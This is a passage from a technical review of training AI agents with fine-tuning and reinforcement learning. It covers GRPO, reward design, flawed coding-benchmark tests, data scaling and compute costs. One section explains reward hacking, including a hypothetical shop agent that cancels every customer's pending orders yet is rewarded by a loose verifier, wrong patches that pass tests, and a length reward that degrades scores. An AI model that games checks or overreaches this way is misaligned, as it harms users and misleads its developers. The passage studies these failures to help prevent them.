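The bicycle shop's customer wants to cancel everything that hasn't been sent. Her only such order is a helmet, but the database also holds other customers' pending orders. The training software opens eight identical copies of the shop, and the model attempts the request once in each. The model picks its tokens partly at random, so the eight rollouts differ. Suppose two cancel only the helmet, three cancel every pending order in the shop, and three give up after trying to cancel the lamp, which has already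 shipped. The verifier gives the first two a reward of 1 and the other six a reward of 0.

Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers published in 2024, turns these rewards into a training signal by comparing each rollout with the rest of its group. The advantage of rollout i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

where rᵢ is its reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Here μ is 0.25 and σ is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each success therefore gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. Training makes the agent's tokens more likely in rollouts with a positive advantage and less likely in the others. An older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second network to predict the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average instead.

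The rarer an outcome is within its group, the more each instance of it counts:

| Successes out of 8 | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, trained models to use a search engine this way. Apart from a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, their objective is

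J = (1/G) Σᵢ (1/nᵢ) Σₜ mᵢₜ min(ρᵢₜAᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ)

G is the number of rollouts in the group, nᵢ is the number of tokens the agent wrote in rollout i, and mᵢₜ is the loss mask from the earlier sections. The ratio ρᵢₜ is a token's probability under the model being updated divided by its probability under the model that produced the rollout. The clip keeps any single update small. If ε is 0.2, for example, raising the probability of a token in a successful rollout by more than 20% doesn't increase the objective any further.

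The mask excludes search results, as it does tool results in supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Jin and colleagues say this keeps training stable.

All the agent's tokens in a rollout share one advantage, so training makes a pointless lookup in a successful rollout more likely, along with the useful calls. This effect partly cancels over many groups, because pointless lookups occur in failed rollouts too. A single reward at the end provides less information about any one step as rollouts get longer.

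### When a group teaches nothing

If all eight rollouts fail, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the task. The same happens if all eight succeed. For a model that succeeds with probability p, the chance of a mixed group is

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

If a model solves a task with probability p, the chance that a group of eight rollouts includes both successes and failures is 99% when p is 0.5, 57% when p is 0.1, and 8% when p is 0.01. Methods that score each rollout against its group's average, such as GRPO, get no training signal from a group whose rollouts all earn the same reward. A model that almost never succeeds therefore wastes nearly all of its rollouts, so weak models usually need SFT first.

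*SWE-TRACE* (Han, Xie and colleagues, 2026) follows this order, with SFT before RL, for coding models of 4 and 30 billion parameters. SWE-Master, another coding project from 2026, does the same. In SWE-TRACE's SFT stage, a teacher model proposes several actions at every step, such as inspecting a file or editing it. A checker with access to the hidden tests and the correct repair picks the best one, which gives the student model short, direct trajectories to copy.

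For single tool calls, SFT before RL can be unnecessary or even harmful. In *ToolRL*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025) trained small models on 4,000 function-calling examples, using either SFT or GRPO with four attempts per request. They split longer conversations into single steps, so the model wrote one response at a time and a program compared it with a reference. The table shows overall scores on BFCL version 3.

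| Model | Untrained | SFT | RL | SFT on 400 examples, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 19.4 | 40.7 | 46.2 | 40.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 33.0 | 42.0 | 53.0 | 46.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.0 | 36.5 | 58.4 | 39.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.1 | 44.2 | 44.1 | 42.5 |

RL alone was clearly best for the three Qwen models and made no difference for Llama. Qian and colleagues suspect that SFT led the models to memorize the examples. The paper's SFT results need some caution because its rows for the 3B and 7B models after SFT on 400 examples match in six of seven columns, which looks like a copying error.

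*Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) found a much smaller difference between SFT and RL with Qwen2.5-7B and 5,518 examples. On BFCL's single-turn tests, the model scored 82.7% after SFT on examples with written reasoning, 83.2% after RL, and 83.2% when half of the examples were used for SFT and half for RL. These models could already make many of the calls before training, so RL started with some groups that contained both correct and incorrect attempts, which provided a training signal.

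### Rewards for format, calls and completed tasks

A program can easily check an attempt's format. ToolRL gives one point if the model's reasoning, calls and reply appear between the right markers in the right order. Search-R1 gives no format reward because its models already followed the format.

For the call itself, ToolRL gives partial credit:

R = 6 × (match / maximum match) − 3

With a single reference call, the match score gives one point for the tool's name, up to one point for using the right set of argument names, and one point for each correct value. Tool-N1, the model from the *Nemotron* paper, gets a reward of 1 only if the format and the entire call are correct, but the arguments can be in any order. Suppose the correct call is the first one in the lamp example, and the shop's cancellation tool takes the same arguments. The ToolRL column includes the format point.

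| Call | Match | ToolRL | Tool-N1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `find_order(customer_id=4471, item="bicycle lamp")` | 4 of 4 | 4 | 1 |
| `find_order(customer_id=4471, item="helmet")` | 3 of 4 | 2.5 | 0 |
| `cancel_order(customer_id=4471, item="bicycle lamp")` | 3 of 4 | 2.5 | 0 |
| `track_shipment(shipment_id="SH-8107")` | 0 of 4 | −2 | 0 |

Under the formula as printed, cancelling the lamp gets the same reward as looking up the wrong item. *MATCH* (2026) calls this problem "credit leakage" and gives credit for arguments only if the tool's name is right. It otherwise keeps partial credit, because an all-or-nothing reward is often zero for every attempt.

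The two 2025 papers reached opposite conclusions about partial credit. In Tool-N1, the model trained with an all-or-nothing reward scored 84.8% on BFCL's single-turn tests, against 82.6% with partial credit for the format and the tool's name. Zhang, Dong and colleagues suggest that partial credit let the model collect reward for superficial features. In ToolRL, replacing partial credit with an exact-match reward lowered the overall score from 46.2% to 36.7% for Qwen2.5-1.5B and from 44.1% to 36.0% for Llama-3.2-3B, but only from 53.0% to 51.4% for Qwen2.5-3B. The 1.5B model's score for recognizing that no tool fitted a request also fell from 56% to 12%.

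Model size may explain part of the disagreement. Tool-N1's comparison used a 7B model, which gets more calls exactly right than a smaller model and so produces more mixed groups under a strict reward. A smaller model may need partial credit to get any signal. No study here tests this directly, and the papers also used different data and parts of BFCL.

Both papers' methods reward one tool call at a time, so the models get little training on longer conversations. ToolRL's best model scored 18.1% on BFCL's multi-turn tasks, and none of its other RL-trained models reached 6%.

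Search-R1 lets the model search several times, up to a limit on actions, before it answers. It rewards only the final answer, giving 1 if the answer exactly matches the reference and 0 otherwise. No one needs to write reference queries, and any sequence of searches within the limit can earn the reward. However, a lucky guess after a useless search also gets full reward. Exact matching also means that a correct answer gets no reward if it is worded differently from the reference.

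Jin and colleagues report average gains of 41% for Qwen2.5-7B and 20% for Qwen2.5-3B on seven sets of factual questions, compared with methods that give the model search results without this training. These are relative gains, so a rise from 30% to 42% correct would count as a 40% gain.

### RL on coding agents

The reward for a coding agent usually depends on whether its patch passes hidden tests. DeepSWE, released in July 2025 by Together AI and the Agentica project, applied RL to Qwen3-32B. *SkyRL-Agent* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained the same model on 4,500 tasks from R2E-Gym, a collection of software tasks with tests. With no SFT, the model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 24.4% to 39.4%. The agent ran in a simple ReAct loop with a file editor and a command line, limited to 100 steps and 40,000 tokens of context. During training, it also had a tool that searched code by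 its syntax tree, which helped it find the relevant functions and produce more successful rollouts to learn from. Cao and colleagues say their model matches earlier ones of similar size at less than half the training cost.

*SWE-Universe* (2026) gives its agents longer runs, with 200 turns and a context of 128,000 tokens. RL raised Qwen3-30B-A3B from about 32% to 42.0% on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages. The 42.0% is the peak of the training curve, so it may be partly luck. This gain is not comparable to the previous one because the benchmark, scaffold and context length all differ.

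### What tests got wrong in SWE-Gym

*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the tests reward the right patches. The paper audits SWE-Gym, a collection of 2,438 tasks from GitHub. Like most such collections, it includes a task if the tests fail on the old code and pass on the real fix. That check doesn't show whether the tests would reject other correct fixes or accept wrong ones.

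Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol read every test condition that a fix had to satisfy and flagged those that might reject a correct patch. An agent then wrote a patch that followed the issue but differed from the real fix in the flagged detail, and ran the tests on it. Of 2,001 tasks, 1,091 (55%) had a test that rejected a patch the models considered reasonable. In about half of these cases, the test required behaviour beyond what the issue described. Other tests required an exact message, an unspecified interface or an arbitrary design choice.

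In one task, the code had to raise an error when asked to remove a permission that didn't exist. The test required the exact wording of the error message, which the issue didn't give. The original model failed all eight attempts. When the wording was added to the issue, the model passed seven of eight.

Two of the researchers checked a sample by hand without seeing the models' verdicts. They agreed that 33 of the 45 flagged conditions required something that neither the issue nor the code settled. One researcher said the same of three of the 30 unflagged conditions, and the other said it of one. The models' verdicts are therefore informative but sometimes too harsh.

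To see whether these defects matter for training, Zhang, Xu and colleagues built four sets of 512 tasks:

- "Original" was a sample of screened SWE-Gym tasks with their tests unchanged.
- "Audited" contained tasks that had passed the audit, 42 of them with a repaired issue text. It matched the original set in size and difficulty, and shared 314 tasks with it.
- "Audited, more tests" was the audited set with extra tests to catch wrong patches.
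- "Original, filtered" replaced the 77 original tasks that the model never solved in eight attempts with tasks it sometimes solved.

They trained Qwen3.5-9B on each set three times with a variant of GRPO, using the SWE-agent scaffold, up to 80 tool calls and a context of 128,000 tokens. Each run had 10,240 rollouts, from 80 updates with eight rollouts for each of 16 tasks. A run on one of the three matched sets took 168 to 401 GPU-hours, or about 21 to 50 hours on a machine with eight GPUs.

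The table shows the percentage of held-out tasks solved per attempt, with the standard deviation across the three runs. The first benchmark is 397 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, run with the training scaffold. The second, SWE-bench Pro, covers other programming languages and was run with a different scaffold, up to 150 calls and a context of 256,000 tokens. Neither shares a code repository with the training tasks.

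| Training set | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 57.2 | 53.8 |
| Original | 60.2 ± 2.1 | 53.5 ± 2.1 |
| Original, filtered | 61.3 ± 2.1 | 51.4 ± 3.0 |
| Audited | 62.6 ± 1.1 | 56.2 ± 1.3 |
| Audited, more tests | 62.6 ± 1.0 | 57.3 ± 3.7 |

Training on the audited tasks gave scores 2.4 and 2.7 points higher than training on the original ones. On SWE-bench Pro, training on the original tasks didn't help. Scores from individual runs overlap on each benchmark, but averaged over both, each of the three audited runs gained more than any of the three original runs. If the audit had made no difference, this ordering would occur by chance one time in 20. This is reasonable evidence for one 9B model, but it is unclear whether larger models would gain as much.

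Developers often drop tasks that a model never solves, assuming they are too hard. In the original set, 74% of these tasks had tests that rejected correct fixes and that the researchers could not repair, compared with 20% of the tasks the model sometimes solved. These flawed, unsolved tasks did little harm, so dropping them would have brought little benefit. Nearly always, every attempt in a group failed, which left the model nothing to learn from. Such tasks made up 11.1% of all groups but only 0.9% of groups with mixed rewards.

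The harmful tasks were flawed ones that the model sometimes solved. They supplied 19.5% of the mixed groups. In one task, the issue called for a warning about an outdated way of passing data to a function but did not specify the wording, while the test required the exact sentence the project used. All eight rollouts in one group added a warning. The two that passed reproduced that sentence, and four others failed only because they worded it differently. The model had presumably seen the sentence in pre-training, so the update rewarded memory instead of a better fix.

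A flawed test can also reward the wrong behaviour. In another issue, the task was to make one function return its results in pages, but the tests also required this change in a second function that the issue didn't mention. Of 40 training rollouts, 30 completed the task as described and got no reward. The only rewarded rollout had also changed the second function. Under the standard GRPO formula, it would receive an advantage of +2.65, and the other seven rollouts in its group would receive −0.38 each.

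The filtered set gave no reliable improvement over the original tasks. Its average score across the two benchmarks was lower, but would have been slightly higher without its worst run. Flawed tasks still accounted for 19.9% of its mixed groups, so filtering by success rate had not fixed the main problem.

### Passing the test without doing the task

A test can also make the opposite error and accept a wrong solution. If the shop's verifier checked only that the helmet was cancelled, the three agents that cancelled everybody's orders would get full reward, and training would make that behaviour more common. This error is more serious in RL than when filtering recordings, because the model keeps generating new attempts and training reinforces whatever scores well. Exploiting such errors is called reward hacking or reward gaming.

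Many patches that pass SWE-Gym's tests are wrong, even before RL. In the audited set, Zhang, Xu and colleagues found 1,854 different passing patches from the original model. At least 26% were wrong, meaning that a script showed they broke something that had worked before. The evidence was unclear for another 37%. One patch passed every test but ignored an option that the user could set.

The extra tests caught about a quarter of the wrong patches in a sample from training. They lowered the training reward by about 13 points on the tasks that had them, but hardly changed the model's behaviour. In the two runs that allowed a comparison, its pass rate on the new tests was only 0.4 and 1.8 points higher than that of a model trained without them. In the runs without the extra tests, the share of passing patches that these tests would have rejected stayed at about 19% throughout training. RL therefore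 neither removed this kind of mistake nor clearly made it more frequent, at least over 80 updates. The held-out scores can't show whether the extra tests helped, because the benchmarks' own tests also accept wrong patches.

ToolRL includes a clearer example of a model earning a reward without getting better at the task. Qian and colleagues added a reward for longer reasoning, up to 512 tokens. The models generally wrote more and earned the reward, but Qwen2.5-1.5B's BFCL score fell from 46.2% to 33.2%, and Qwen2.5-3B's fell from 53.0% to 48.9%. Llama-3.2-3B's score rose by just under one percentage point.

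Changes to the environment can block some shortcuts. In the SWE-Gym audit, researchers removed all later versions from each project's history so that an agent couldn't look up the real fix. Hiding the tests prevents an agent from editing them or writing code that handles only the tested cases. Neither measure helps if the tests check the wrong thing.

### Unstable training and slow rollouts

More training can make an agent worse. On a separate set of 100 tasks, models trained on the original SWE-Gym tasks peaked at 52.5% after 30 updates and fell to 48.0% after 80. Those trained on the audited tasks ended at 53.0%. Flawed rewards may therefore do more damage the longer training continues, and developers need to test versions saved during training instead of just keeping the last one.

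Long tasks add another source of instability. An agent may take a hundred steps before it receives a single pass-or-fail result, which gives little indication of which steps mattered. Han and colleagues use a second model to score intermediate steps against a written list of criteria. This gives more frequent feedback, but the agent could learn to get high scores from the second model without completing the task.

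The update can also be distorted because one program usually generates the rollouts and another trains the model, and the two can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. The ratio ρ is then wrong before the model has changed. Converting the model's output to text and back can split it into different tokens, with a similar effect. SkyRL-Agent therefore records the exact tokens and, where available, their probabilities. It also stores each call to the model separately, because an agent that summarizes its own history no longer produces one continuous text to train on.

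Rollouts are slow because much of the work does not use the GPUs. The software has to start a container for each attempt, run the agent's commands and then run the tests. If every attempt in a batch is starting up or being tested at once, the GPUs sit idle. Cao and colleagues let these stages overlap, so that some agents write while others wait for a container or a test result. This kept the GPUs about 90% busy during rollout generation and made that stage 1.55 times faster on a batch of 512 rollouts. *SWE-Universe* reports that its own asynchronous system runs two to four times faster than existing ones. RL still costs more than SFT, in large part because the model must produce new rollouts throughout training, whereas SFT can reuse the same recordings.

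## How performance grows with the amount and variety of data

Anyone who fine-tunes a model on recorded trajectories has to decide how many to produce and whether to put the effort into new tools, new tasks for existing tools, or new data for existing tasks. Most papers on agent datasets test one mixture at one or two sizes, which isn't enough to separate the effects of these choices. Szot, Abnar and colleagues separated them by training 849 models on different selections from one synthetic collection (*Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, 2026). They found that variety matters more as the collection grows. Other researchers claim that a few dozen or a few hundred well-chosen trajectories are enough.

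### Apps, tasks and databases

SynthAPI, the generator that Szot and colleagues built at Apple, writes its environments as programs, as EnvScaler and Agent World Model do. For each app, Gemini 3.1 Pro lists what a user might do, then writes a database schema, then writes the functions that read or change the database. The 64 apps fall into eight categories, such as shopping, finance and messaging, and contain 10,472 functions (APIs), of which 6,266 change data.

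For each task, Gemini writes an instruction, a verifier, a starting database and a reference solution. Software discards the task if these parts are inconsistent with each other. Each task uses only one app.

The agent acts by writing short Python programs. Its prompt contains no tool descriptions, so it has to list the apps, list the tools in an app and read the documentation for the tools it needs. It must also call a completion function within 32 steps, or the attempt fails.

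Four settings determine the make-up of a training set. The table illustrates them with the bicycle shop.

| Setting | What it counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Apps | The shop is one app, and a music player would be another |
| T | Instructions per app | "Cancel anything that hasn't been sent" and "Change my address" are two |
| S | Starting databases per instruction | The same cancellation request, with different orders on file |
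| D | Batches of data per database | One batch holds what the task needs, and each further batch adds irrelevant orders |

The number of tasks is N = A × T × S. Raising D adds no tasks but makes the right record harder to find.

At full size, the collection has 458,752 tasks. The teacher, GLM-5.2, attempted each task up to four times, and the researchers kept the first successful attempt. The trajectories contain 5.9 billion tokens. GLM-5.2 wrote 721 million of them, or 12%, and only these count towards the loss. The researchers used SFT to train Qwen3.5 student models with 2, 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters, normally in a single pass over the data.

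Szot and colleagues compared the students by combining their results on AppWorld and on 100 tasks in four new SynthAPI apps. On each test, a student scores 0 if it does no better than before training, and 1 if it matches the best result of any trained student of any size.

### When new apps help more than new tasks

The first comparison held S at 1 and D at 2 and divided the tasks among different numbers of apps. For the 9B student, eight apps gave the best results with 64 to 512 tasks, and 64 apps were clearly best with 4,096 or more tasks. Szot and colleagues suggest that concentrated practice on a few sets of tools produces faster gains at first.

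The lower end of this range is weaker evidence than it seems. Every app in the comparison had at least eight tasks, so a set of 64 tasks could come only from eight apps, and a training set with 64 apps had at least 512 tasks. The two extremes, eight apps and 64 apps, were therefore compared directly only at 512 tasks or more.

Even with 1,024 tasks per app, the tasks used a median of 51% of each app's tools, so the benefit of adding apps cannot be explained simply by running out of unused tools in the existing ones.

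The best number of databases per instruction also rose with the number of tasks. It was one up to 512 tasks, two from 512 to 4,096, and four beyond that. A student model that sees a cancellation request with only one set of orders can partly memorize which order to cancel, but with four sets it has to learn to look up the right one. Extra distractor data also helped at large budgets, where D = 4 did much better than D = 1 or 2.

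### The scaling law

Szot and colleagues fitted one formula to all four settings:

P = σ(c₀ + c_A log₂(A·S·D)) × σ(b₀ + b_T log₂ T)^ν

P is the predicted score, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The first factor is the maximum score the student can reach, which rises with the number of apps, databases per instruction and batches of data. The second is the fraction of that maximum the student does reach, which rises with the number of instructions per app. The researchers fitted the constants c₀, c_A, b₀, b_T and ν separately for each model size.

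For the 9B student, these values are −0.25, 0.236, −0.41, 0.495 and 1.46. The table shows four cases calculated from them with S = 1 and D = 2.

| Apps | Tasks per app | Total tasks | Ceiling | Share reached | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 64 | 512 | 0.67 | 90% | 0.60 |
| 64 | 8 | 512 | 0.80 | 65% | 0.52 |
| 8 | 512 | 4,096 | 0.67 | 97% | 0.65 |
| 64 | 64 | 4,096 | 0.80 | 90% | 0.72 |

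Training on 64 apps gives the student model a higher performance ceiling than training on eight, but 512 tasks spread over 64 apps are too few per app for it to get near that ceiling. With 4,096 tasks, the student trained on eight apps has almost reached its own ceiling, so more tasks in the same apps add little.

To test the formula, the researchers fitted it without the quarter of runs that used the most training compute. Some of the held-out runs used 16 times as much compute as any run in the fit. Its average error on the held-out runs was 0.0285, against 0.1706 for a formula based only on the number of tasks. The better formula has only one more constant, so extra flexibility is unlikely to explain the difference.

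The formula multiplies A, S and D together, so doubling any one of them has the same predicted effect. This is a simplifying assumption, and a good overall fit does not show that adding an app helps exactly as much as adding another batch of distractors.

### Two ways to spend 32,768 tasks

Szot and colleagues then compared two mixtures of equal size. The less varied one had 32 apps, 1,024 instructions per app, one database per instruction and D = 2. The more varied one had 64 apps, 128 instructions per app, four databases per instruction and D = 4. The table shows the percentage of tasks in AppWorld's challenge split that models solved after training on each mixture and on the whole collection.

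| Student | Untrained | 32,768 tasks, less varied | 32,768 tasks, more varied | All 458,752 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 14.7 | 38.4 | 45.0 | 66.4 |
| 9B | 26.4 | 53.0 | 56.2 | 77.0 |
| 27B | 61.5 | 73.8 | 74.1 | 81.5 |

The more varied mixture added 6.6 points for the 4B student but only 0.3 for the 27B student. These gains come partly from D, which also differs between the mixtures and doesn't count toward the task budget. For the 4B student, the formula predicts a combined score of 0.67 for the less varied mixture and 0.72 for the more varied one. It also predicts about 0.72 for the less varied mixture if only D is doubled. The separate experiments on apps and databases are therefore better evidence for spreading out a fixed number of tasks.

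The amount of data also mattered a great deal. Training the 4B student on the whole collection instead of the more varied mixture added 21.4 points, about three times the gain from switching to that mixture. The full run used 14 times as many tasks and made four passes over them.

On AppWorld's normal split, only training on the full collection clearly improved the 4B and 27B models, which then solved 81.0% and 90.6% of tasks, respectively. In the smaller runs, the 4B model fell from 47.5% before training to 39.3% with the less varied mixture and 47.0% with the more varied one. The 27B model also did slightly worse with either mixture.

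Part of the improvement probably comes from learning the interface. Every test used SynthAPI's prompt and its method of finding tools, and limited each action to 4,096 tokens, including reasoning. An untrained model could fail by reasoning for too long or by never calling the completion function. The students had learned from a teacher whose median action was 459 tokens. The untrained 4B model solved 0.3% of the tasks in the new SynthAPI apps, which would be surprising if task difficulty were the only obstacle.

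### Large datasets that made students worse

Nemotron-Agentic, a dataset from NVIDIA, has about 335,000 trajectories in which a language model simulates the tools. Szot and colleagues trained the 4B and 9B students on all of it and ran four tests on each. In five of the eight cases, the student scored lower than before training. The largest drop was on BFCL's multi-turn tasks, where the 4B student fell from 27.3% to 15.9%. The researchers attribute the poor results to short, simple tasks. The unfamiliar interface may have contributed.

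Two older datasets with simulated tools also did badly. On AppWorld's challenge split, the 9B model scored 12.4% after training on ToolACE and 15.7% after training on ToolAlpaca, compared with 26.4% with neither. Simulation alone cannot explain this, because a newer dataset, SimSAT, also simulates its tools but has tasks that take many more steps, and training on it raised the score to 65.4%.

In *DIVE*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied variety with real tools. Their system calls the tools first and then writes a question that the results can answer, so every task has a solution. It covers 373 tools for general use, finance, biology, medicine and academic research. They trained Qwen3-8B on 48,000 trajectories from this system and, separately, on 48,000 research tasks that needed only web search and browsing. The same teacher produced both sets. Across the paper's tests, the model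 trained on the varied tools averaged 32.2, and the one trained on search and browsing averaged 22.5.

In another comparison, the student did better on unfamiliar tasks after training on 12,000 trajectories from four specialist domains than after training on 48,000 search-and-browse trajectories. The two sets differ in the kind of question as well as the number of tools, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of tool variety. A further experiment came closer by comparing two ways to expand a set of finance-tool trajectories from 12,000 to 48,000. Adding tools from new domains brought larger and longer-lasting gains than drawing new combinations of the same finance tools.

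### How far the law extends

The SynthAPI law comes from one data generator, one teacher and one family of students. Szot and colleagues checked part of it on SimSAT's data, using sets of 128 to 1,024 tasks. Fewer apps were generally better up to 512 tasks, but at 1,024 tasks, 32 apps did better than 16. This supports a crossover, but the constants may differ for other data, so a developer can't rely on the formula to forecast results for their own numbers of apps and tasks.

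The law also covers only SFT, because running RL for every setting would have been too expensive. DIVE offers some evidence that variety remains useful in RL. RL added an average of 4.6 points to the score after SFT with training data from one domain, and 5.6 points with data from four. These averages cover all 24 possible orders of adding the domains, but the difference between them is small.

Finally, agents in SynthAPI never need to question a user, because their instructions contain everything they can't look up. If a customer with two open orders wrote "cancel my order", a good agent would ask which one, but SynthAPI's training data doesn't teach this. The law therefore doesn't predict how much data an agent needs for conversations like those in τ-bench. The generated databases also lack the long email threads and documents that many office tasks involve.

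### The case for a few good examples

Chen and colleagues note in their paper on pruning trajectories that earlier studies of other kinds of fine-tuning found that small, selected datasets could match larger, noisier ones. Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2025) made the boldest version of this claim for agents in *LIMI*. They fine-tuned GLM-4.5, an open-weight model with 355 billion parameters, on 78 trajectories, and its average score on AgencyBench rose from 45.1% to 73.5%.

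Of the 78 requests, 60 came from professional developers and researchers, and GPT-5 wrote the other 18 from GitHub pull requests. Four doctoral students then worked through every request with GPT-5 until they succeeded. The resulting trajectories are long, averaging 42,400 tokens, so the dataset is small but larger than one might expect from 78 examples. It has about 3.3 million tokens in total, roughly as many as 260 average SynthAPI trajectories.

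Xiao and colleagues also trained GLM-4.5 on three existing datasets:

| Training data | Trajectories | AgencyBench score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 45.1 |
| CC-Bench | 260 | 29.2 |
| AFM web tasks | 7,610 | 36.7 |
| AFM coding tasks | 10,000 | 47.8 |
| LIMI | 78 | 73.5 |

LIMI reports that a model trained on its 78 trajectories scored 53.7% higher than the model trained on 10,000 examples, a difference of 25.7 percentage points. The two training sets also differed in teacher, kind of task and scaffold, so the comparison does not show that fewer examples are better. A direct test would have compared the 78 trajectories with several hundred made in the same way.

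AgencyBench is also a narrow test. It has only ten tasks, drawn from the same two areas as the training data, software development and research. The paper illustrates its requests with a five-stage project to build a Gomoku game, and one of the test tasks is to build the same game in nearly the same stages. If the example request was in the training data, the score partly reflects training on a near-copy of a test task.

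Gains on other benchmarks were much smaller. Across seven scores, GLM-4.5 averaged 42.1 before training and 45.6 afterwards when run in the command-line scaffold that the researchers had used to record the trajectories. Without the scaffold, it averaged 48.7 before training and about 50 afterwards. The scaffold had lowered the original model's scores, and training recovered some of the loss. LIMI is therefore good evidence that a few long examples can adapt a strong model to a particular scaffold and type of work, but weak evidence that they improve agent skill in general.

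In *Beyond Quantity*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) make the more moderate claim that variety matters more than volume. Their method, TDScaling, starts with 30,000 tool definitions from services that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. Software selects groups of related tools that together cover as many functions as possible. Language models then play the user, the agent and the tools, while the system records which tools and patterns of reasoning are still rare and requests more examples of them.

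The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B on 500 and on 5,000 of the resulting trajectories. The average in the table combines BFCL with the three domains of τ²-bench.

| Training trajectories | BFCL multi-turn | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29.4 | 41.5 |
| 500 | 36.7 | 49.0 |
| 5,000 | 40.4 | 52.5 |

The first 500 TDScaling trajectories produced about two-thirds of the total gain, and the next 4,500 produced the rest. Models trained on 5,000 trajectories from one of three rival datasets had average scores of 42.8 to 45.9, all lower than the model trained on 500 TDScaling trajectories.

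When the researchers removed all of TDScaling's special steps, 500 trajectories raised the BFCL score by less than a point. This shows that the quality of a small set matters, but removing the steps changed more than variety. The paper's measure of variety is also hard to interpret. A language model invents a label for the reasoning in each trajectory, and the researchers calculate

H = −Σ p(m) log p(m)

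where p(m) is the share of trajectories with label m. They report a value of 8.97 for their data. For 500 trajectories, measured in bits, that is the highest possible value, and it occurs only if every trajectory has its own label. If they measured it that way, the score may reflect inventive labelling as much as varied reasoning.

Quantity also mattered at this scale in a study of coding agents. *A Systematic Evaluation of Trajectory Data Curation for LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares training on random trajectories with training on those that scored highest for quality. Doubling the number of trajectories from 500 to 1,000 reduced the loss by about 0.060, while choosing the best 500 instead of a random 500 reduced it by only 0.003. The advantage of selection grew to 0.014 at 2,000 trajectories. The loss measures how well the student predicts good trajectories, which may not correspond closely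 to how many tasks it completes.

### Whether the starting model explains the difference

These results may be compatible because strong models already have most of the skills and need only a few examples to apply them, while weaker models need many examples to learn them. The SynthAPI constants fit this explanation. With eight instructions per app, the formula predicts that the 2B student reaches 15% of its ceiling, the 4B 47%, the 9B 65% and the 27B 76%. LIMI's results also fit. The same 78 trajectories raised the smaller GLM-4.5-Air from 17.0% to 34.3%, which is still below the larger model's score before training.

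The starting model can't be the main explanation for LIMI's result, because all the models in its comparison of datasets began as GLM-4.5, yet their final scores ranged from 29.2% to 73.5%. The lowest score came from a set of only 260 trajectories, so a strong starting model did not make a small dataset sufficient.

Small datasets also helped models that started out weaker. TDScaling's 500 trajectories raised the average score of Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B by 7.5 points and that of a general Qwen3 model, which started almost seven points lower, by 6.8 points. FireAct's 500 trajectories improved Llama 2, which had little tool training, on one kind of question. Strong models can still benefit from large datasets. Training on 32,768 tasks raised the 27B SynthAPI student from 61.5% to 74.1%, and using the full collection added another 7.4 points.

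The match between training and use explains more of the pattern. LIMI's trajectories used the same scaffold and covered the same subject areas as the test on which they helped most, whereas AppWorld's tools were new to the SynthAPI student models. A developer who needs an agent for one scaffold and a narrow range of work can reasonably start with a few hundred good trajectories and check whether more would help. For an agent that must handle unfamiliar tools, the evidence favours training on thousands of tasks across many apps. It is still unknown how much prior agent training reduces that number, because none of these studies varied prior agent training while keeping the model's size and the new data the same.

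## What it costs in compute, money and skill

Computing time for the training run is often a small part of the cost of fine-tuning an agent. Developers also pay for the teacher model's attempts, for environments and for failed runs, and they need people who can work out why a run failed. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, published unusually detailed costs for a coding agent called SERA, so some of these items can be separated.

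### Estimating a training run

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Two belong to the forward pass, in which the model predicts the next token, and four to the backward pass, which works out how to change the weights. For N parameters and D tokens, the total is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Training a 9B model once over the 5.9 billion tokens of the SynthAPI collection therefore takes

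6 × (9 × 10⁹) × (5.9 × 10⁹) ≈ 3.2 × 10²⁰ operations

If a GPU performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, the run takes about 800,000 GPU-seconds, or 220 GPU-hours. At $2 per H100-hour, the price Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026) assume in *SERA*, it costs about $440.

Loss masking does not reduce the compute a run needs. Only 12% of SynthAPI's tokens count towards the loss, but the model has to process the tool results to predict what the agent wrote next, and the backward pass runs through them too. An estimate based only on the teacher's 721 million tokens would give 27 GPU-hours, about an eighth of the correct figure.

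The assumed speed may be optimistic. Shen and colleagues put the cost of training a 32B model at 5.6 cents per trajectory, with three passes over sequences of up to 32,768 tokens. That pays for 101 seconds of GPU time, and the formula puts the work at no more than 1.9 × 10¹⁶ operations per trajectory. By this estimate, their GPUs performed at most about 1.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. At that speed, the 9B run would take 470 GPU-hours and cost $950. The formula leaves out the work of comparing distant tokens with each other, which grows with the length of a trajectory and probably explains part of the gap between this speed and the assumed one.

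Either figure is tiny compared with pre-training. Meta reported pre-training Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens. Training a 9B model on that many tokens would take about 8 × 10²³ operations, roughly 2,500 times as many as the fine-tune.

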